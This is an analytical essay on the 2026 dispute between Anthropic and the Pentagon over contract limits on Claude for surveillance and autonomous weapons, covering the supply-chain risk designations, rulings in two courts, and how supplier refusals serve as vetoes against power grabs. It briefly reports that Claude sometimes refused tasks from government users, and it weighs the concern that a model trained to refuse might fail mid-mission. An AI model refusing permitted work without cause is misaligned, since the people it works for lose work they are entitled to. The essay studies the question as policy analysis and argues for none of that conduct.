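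The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

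The government's strongest argument is that an army needs to know in advance what its equipment will do. Claude had sometimes refused tasks from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in an operation overseas, so a commander might discover a restriction in the middle of a battle. In a statement carried by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche also argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon. Supporters of the government's position can add that the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so Congress and the courts would still set limits.

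Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. The company also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer too little protection. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

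Hegseth's phrase "veto power" is accurate only in the sense that the contract could not change without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could not stop military operations, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else and the two limits covered whole categories of use rather than individual decisions. The disagreement over the overseas operation weakens this defence of Anthropic, because somebody has to decide whether a particular mission falls into a prohibited category, and a supplier that insists on its own reading gains some influence over the mission. A clause naming a neutral person to settle such questions quickly might have met part of the Pentagon's concern.

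The surveillance limit is more relevant to a power grab than the other limit. A leader planning a self-coup would gain a great deal from using an AI system to monitor every critic. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way, and the dispute was about what the contract would allow.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge each in a different court.

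| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, section 4713 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

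In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found the government's evidence weak. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures that Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, a claim the government later abandoned. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

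Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. Immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here".

Her ruling struck down the first designation, the government-wide ban, and an order forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. It did not restore Anthropic as a supplier. As Lin (2026) had written in an earlier order in the case, the Pentagon remained free to move to other AI providers by lawful means. The courts could therefore protect Anthropic from some of the punishment, but they could not make anyone buy from it.

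The D.C. Circuit had already been more cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The refusal fits Posner and Vermeule's expectation that judges will defer to the executive in a crisis.

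In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. The law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

 

Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract limits through training, so Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. He also found no retaliation, because in his view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions.

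Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts, but not why Lin saw retaliation and Katsas saw a dispute over contract terms in the same events. Lin's evidence that the government behaved inconsistently is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. It fits better with Katsas's narrower concern that Claude might refuse a task, because the Pentagon could want the model and still object to its limits.

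The majority's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants technical vetoes. A limit that exists only in a contract is easy to ignore, so people who worry about power grabs would prefer to train the model to refuse. But Katsas treated a supplier's ability to train its model this way as a reason to exclude the supplier. If his reading stands, building refusals that are hard to bypass would make a company easier to punish.

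Having two laws to choose from also helped the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once. If a company has a 60% chance of defeating each designation, and the two results are independent, it has only a 36% chance of defeating both.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still calling the company a supply-chain risk.

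### The terms other suppliers accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted that standard for classified work in February. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI says its contracts contain limits much like the ones Anthropic wanted. The principles it published in July rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these limits are as firm as they sound, it is hard to see why the Pentagon could accept them from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

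The wording may explain the difference. The contract language OpenAI published in February allowed use for all lawful purposes, and it barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so a limit tied to that policy gives the supplier much less power to refuse than one that can change only with the supplier's consent. This explanation would be weaker if later contracts use firmer language.

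### When a refusal binds

A veto constrains others only if its holder is hard to replace, punish or do without. OpenAI's directors and Anthropic both had a right to refuse, but Altman could take his team to Microsoft, and the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI and xAI.

The Pentagon could not replace Anthropic immediately. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and it reportedly used the company's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic was still useful during those months, but this gave it little protection. A government that cannot easily replace a supplier may try to compel it instead, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. Being irreplaceable protects a veto holder only where the law, or the practical difficulty of forcing skilled people to work, prevents compulsion.

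Punishment for refusing can also cost a company far more than the refusal itself. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. By Anthropic's figures, that is at least ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic could bear the loss because most of its customers were elsewhere, and investors still bought its shares when it listed on the Nasdaq in November. A smaller company that depended on military sales might have given in, and other suppliers will have noticed how much Anthropic lost.

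Competition between suppliers weakens each one's veto, even if nobody punishes a supplier for refusing. Suppose four companies could each provide what a government wants, and each has an independent 30% chance of accepting a dangerous term. The government needs only one of them, so it has a 76% chance of getting the term. A committee works the same way if any one member can approve an order. Forethought recommends that several AI projects supply a military, so that a single hidden loyalty cannot corrupt all its weapons. That advice still makes sense, but following it makes any one supplier's contract veto less reliable.

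A law that imposed the same limit on every supplier would stop the government from getting around a refusal by changing companies. It would also move the decision from executives to legislators, which would answer much of the objection that nobody elected Anthropic. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Someone would still have to detect violations, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

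Both disputes involved people who mostly stayed within the law or obeyed the courts. Microsoft made a job offer, OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, and the government defended its designations before judges. Someone trying to seize power might ignore a ruling like Lin's, so these cases probably understate the pressure a veto holder would face in a coup. They may also understate the support a veto holder could attract, because employees who would not risk their jobs over a disputed dismissal or a contract clause might risk them to stop a coup.
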